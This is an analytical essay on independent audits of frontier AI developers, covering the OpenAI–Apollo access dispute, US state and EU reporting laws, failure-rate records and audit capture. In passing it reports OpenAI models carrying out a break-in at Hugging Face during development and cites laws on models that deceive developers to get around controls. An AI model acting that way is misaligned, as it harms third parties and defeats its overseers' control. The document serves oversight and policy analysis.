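By early December, OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about what Apollo could see. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes both sides. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company intended to give. He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during the talks.

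Chen had some basis for calling the access "initial", because OpenAI's announcement described a first stage. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement as promising "selected public and unreleased models" for that stage, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo would get less than that. It could perhaps check the claim about training for one model, but could hardly check what models had done during internal use. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, called the access insufficient to assess the claims.

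The reporting terms are more favourable to Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. An outside-view auditor should ask for the same right to report refusals, since a refusal to confirm how long a filter was off would be informative.

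### What the law requires

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains the idea behind California's SB 53, which is that companies design and disclose their own ways of managing risk and government bodies check what they say. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The details below come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

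| Law | In force | Safety framework | Incident reports | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published | Within 15 days | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published | Within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Published | Required | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Part of a voluntary code of practice | Without undue delay | No yearly audit, but the Commission can evaluate models itself |

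The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits won't necessarily include an outside view, because auditors may check only whether the developer followed its own framework.

A framework's scope may also leave gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for California's law and the EU AI Act, covers models the company has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that someone or something gets around oversight. An auditor would have to ask separately about internal tests that run without the public safeguards.

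The penalties vary greatly. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the law's $500 million threshold. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The records an auditor needs

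Red-teamers mainly need access to the system, and someone checking an argument's logic mainly needs the safety case. An outside-view auditor also needs operating records that developers rarely publish.

| Record | What the auditor can calculate from it |
|---|---|
| Number of demands | The share of demands on which a safeguard failed |
| Outages | How often a safeguard stops working, and for how long |
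| Time and traffic without coverage | How much use had no protection, even when the safeguard was running elsewhere |
| Repair times | How long a known bypass or fault stayed open |
| Near misses | How often only one remaining safeguard prevented harm |

The number of demands is the hardest to obtain, because a developer counts only the harmful requests that it recognises. It can estimate the rest by having people review a random sample of traffic. Suppose they find 20 harmful requests among 100,000, and the filter missed two of the 20. That suggests a miss rate of 10%, and about 100,000 harmful requests in a month with 500 million requests. But with only 20 harmful requests in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%. The developer would need a much larger sample to support a precise claim.

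Near misses are valuable because serious incidents are rare. Suppose a developer had no serious incidents last year, but on 12 occasions an attack got past every safeguard except the last. If that last safeguard fails on 5% of demands, the chance of getting through all 12 without harm is:

0.95¹² ≈ 54%

A year without a serious incident is therefore about what the developer should have expected even if the risk was serious. If the next year had as many attacks of this kind, the chance of at least one serious incident would be 46%.

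Someone also has to act on these records. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report counted 85 earlier events since October 2021 in which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about one for every 11,000 of the airport's roughly 944,000 commercial flights in that period. A later report, described in the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*, found that the aviation regulator and the Army had not adequately identified and addressed weaknesses in their safety systems.

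### Will the new laws produce rates?

Incident-reporting laws will mostly produce counts. Suppose a state receives 12 reports in one year and 24 the next, while the number of demands on developers' safeguards grows from one million to three million. The count doubles, but the rate falls from 12 to 8 reports per million demands. A state that collected only the reports couldn't tell that safeguards had improved.

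The laws also don't require developers to report many failures. As passed in 2025, California's law requires reports of catastrophic harm, and of stolen model weights or loss of control if these cause death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They don't seem to have to report a filter that was off for a week without causing harm. The state's yearly summaries of incidents, which start in 2027, will be anonymous, so an outside auditor can't use them to compare developers.

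The reports will still be useful as counter-examples and can show auditors kinds of failure that a safety case left out. To get failure rates, regulators could require a short yearly return from every developer, including those with no incidents. The return would give the number of demands, the hours each safeguard was off, the near misses and the repair times, using common definitions. *Trust but Verify* says that California needs to make sure developers report enough information about serious incidents, but a failure rate depends just as much on information about days without incidents.

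### When to audit

An audit just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests on a finished model couldn't have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models carried it out earlier in development. The first audit should therefore come before a developer starts using a model internally, or before training if the safety case covers the training run.

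A full audit before every update would be impractical. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about six person-months of work, and Apollo planned 24 person-months at OpenAI. Google DeepMind allowed four months for successors under its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a four-month audit could finish just as the case expired.

The developer could instead keep the operating records up to date and have auditors check a sample every month. A full audit would follow when one of these happens:

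- The developer changes the base model, gives the model new tools or opens it to a new group of users.
- Somebody finds a general way past a safeguard, or past a similar one at another company.
- A measured failure rate goes above the rate in the safety case.
- The case reaches its expiry date.

The second trigger is easy to overlook because nothing has changed at the developer. But a new attack on a competitor's filter changes the reference class, and the developer's own filter may be just as weak if it is built on the same model.

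### What an adverse finding should lead to

The developer should decide what each type of finding will lead to before the audit starts, while nobody knows which will apply. Otherwise, the people who want to release the model will be deciding how much a bad result matters. The response should depend on the problem:

- If records are missing, the developer has to use the base rate until it has collected them.
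- If a claim was too strong but the risk stays below the threshold, the developer corrects the safety case and carries on.
- If the audited risk is above the threshold, the developer limits the model's use, adds an independent safeguard or delays the release.
- If a safeguard is off or has a known bypass, the developer restricts the affected use at once and does the analysis afterwards.

Leaders may have good reason to overrule an auditor, for example when the finding depends on a poorly matched reference class. They should give their reasons in writing to the board, and to the regulator if one is involved. A later audit can check how those decisions turned out.

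Developers already disagree about what would justify a pause. OpenAI announced one for some of its work in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might make a pause necessary. An auditor could restate Anthropic's claim as a failure rate for those safeguards and check it.

### Independence, secrecy and cost

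Auditors who work inside a company may become too friendly with its staff to criticise it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, raised this concern in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". But Chiodo also says auditors mainly need access to people, because nobody can make sense of a million documents alone. Rotating the auditors would help, as would having one group collect the records and another write the verdict.

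Money can compromise independence too. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its long assessment, though it got free use of the company's models. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four outside evaluators, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A regulator could avoid this problem by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself.

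Developers have good reason to keep some evidence secret, since a detailed account of an open bypass would help attackers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but Anthropic said it made them to avoid helping other developers move faster. That argument is much weaker for the records in an outside-view audit. Knowing that a filter was off for 0.4% of the year, for example, wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. Developers could publish most of these rates and delay only those that would reveal an open weakness.

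According to Faisal, OpenAI resists public oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. This may be true of experiments on a new model, where expert evaluators are scarce. Comparing outage logs takes less specialised knowledge, and regulators in other industries already set default failure rates and claim limits. Of the three, only a regulator can demand the same records from every developer, which a good reference class needs.

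The most workable division of labour is probably for developers to keep the records, outside evaluators to check them against the raw logs, and a regulator to combine them across companies. Until a regulator does this, outside evaluators could agree on common definitions and publish the rates they are allowed to share.

### How an audit becomes a formality

The Nimrod's independent adviser signed off the safety case without reading the manufacturer's reports. An AI audit could fail less obviously if a competent auditor sees only what the developer selects and nobody has to act on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

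A long run of favourable verdicts is one warning sign. Suppose half of all safety cases have an important flaw, and a good audit finds it 80% of the time. Each audit then has a 60% chance of finding nothing, and the chance that ten independent audits in a row find nothing is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The developer's safety cases may be excellent, but somebody should test the auditor before assuming so. The tester could insert known faults into a copy of a safety case, such as a reference class that omits failures or a log that omits an outage, and count how many the auditor finds. METR noticed that one blank survey answer had become a "no", and an auditor that careful would probably do well on this test.

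Another sign is that findings don't lead to action. A regulator or board can ask what share of findings were still open after 90 days, how often leaders overruled the auditor, and whether any audit has ever delayed a release or narrowed a model's use. It can also compare the wording of successive safety cases. If a developer lowers its claimed failure rate after an adverse audit without adding a safeguard or collecting new evidence, it has probably learned to satisfy the auditor instead of fixing the problem.
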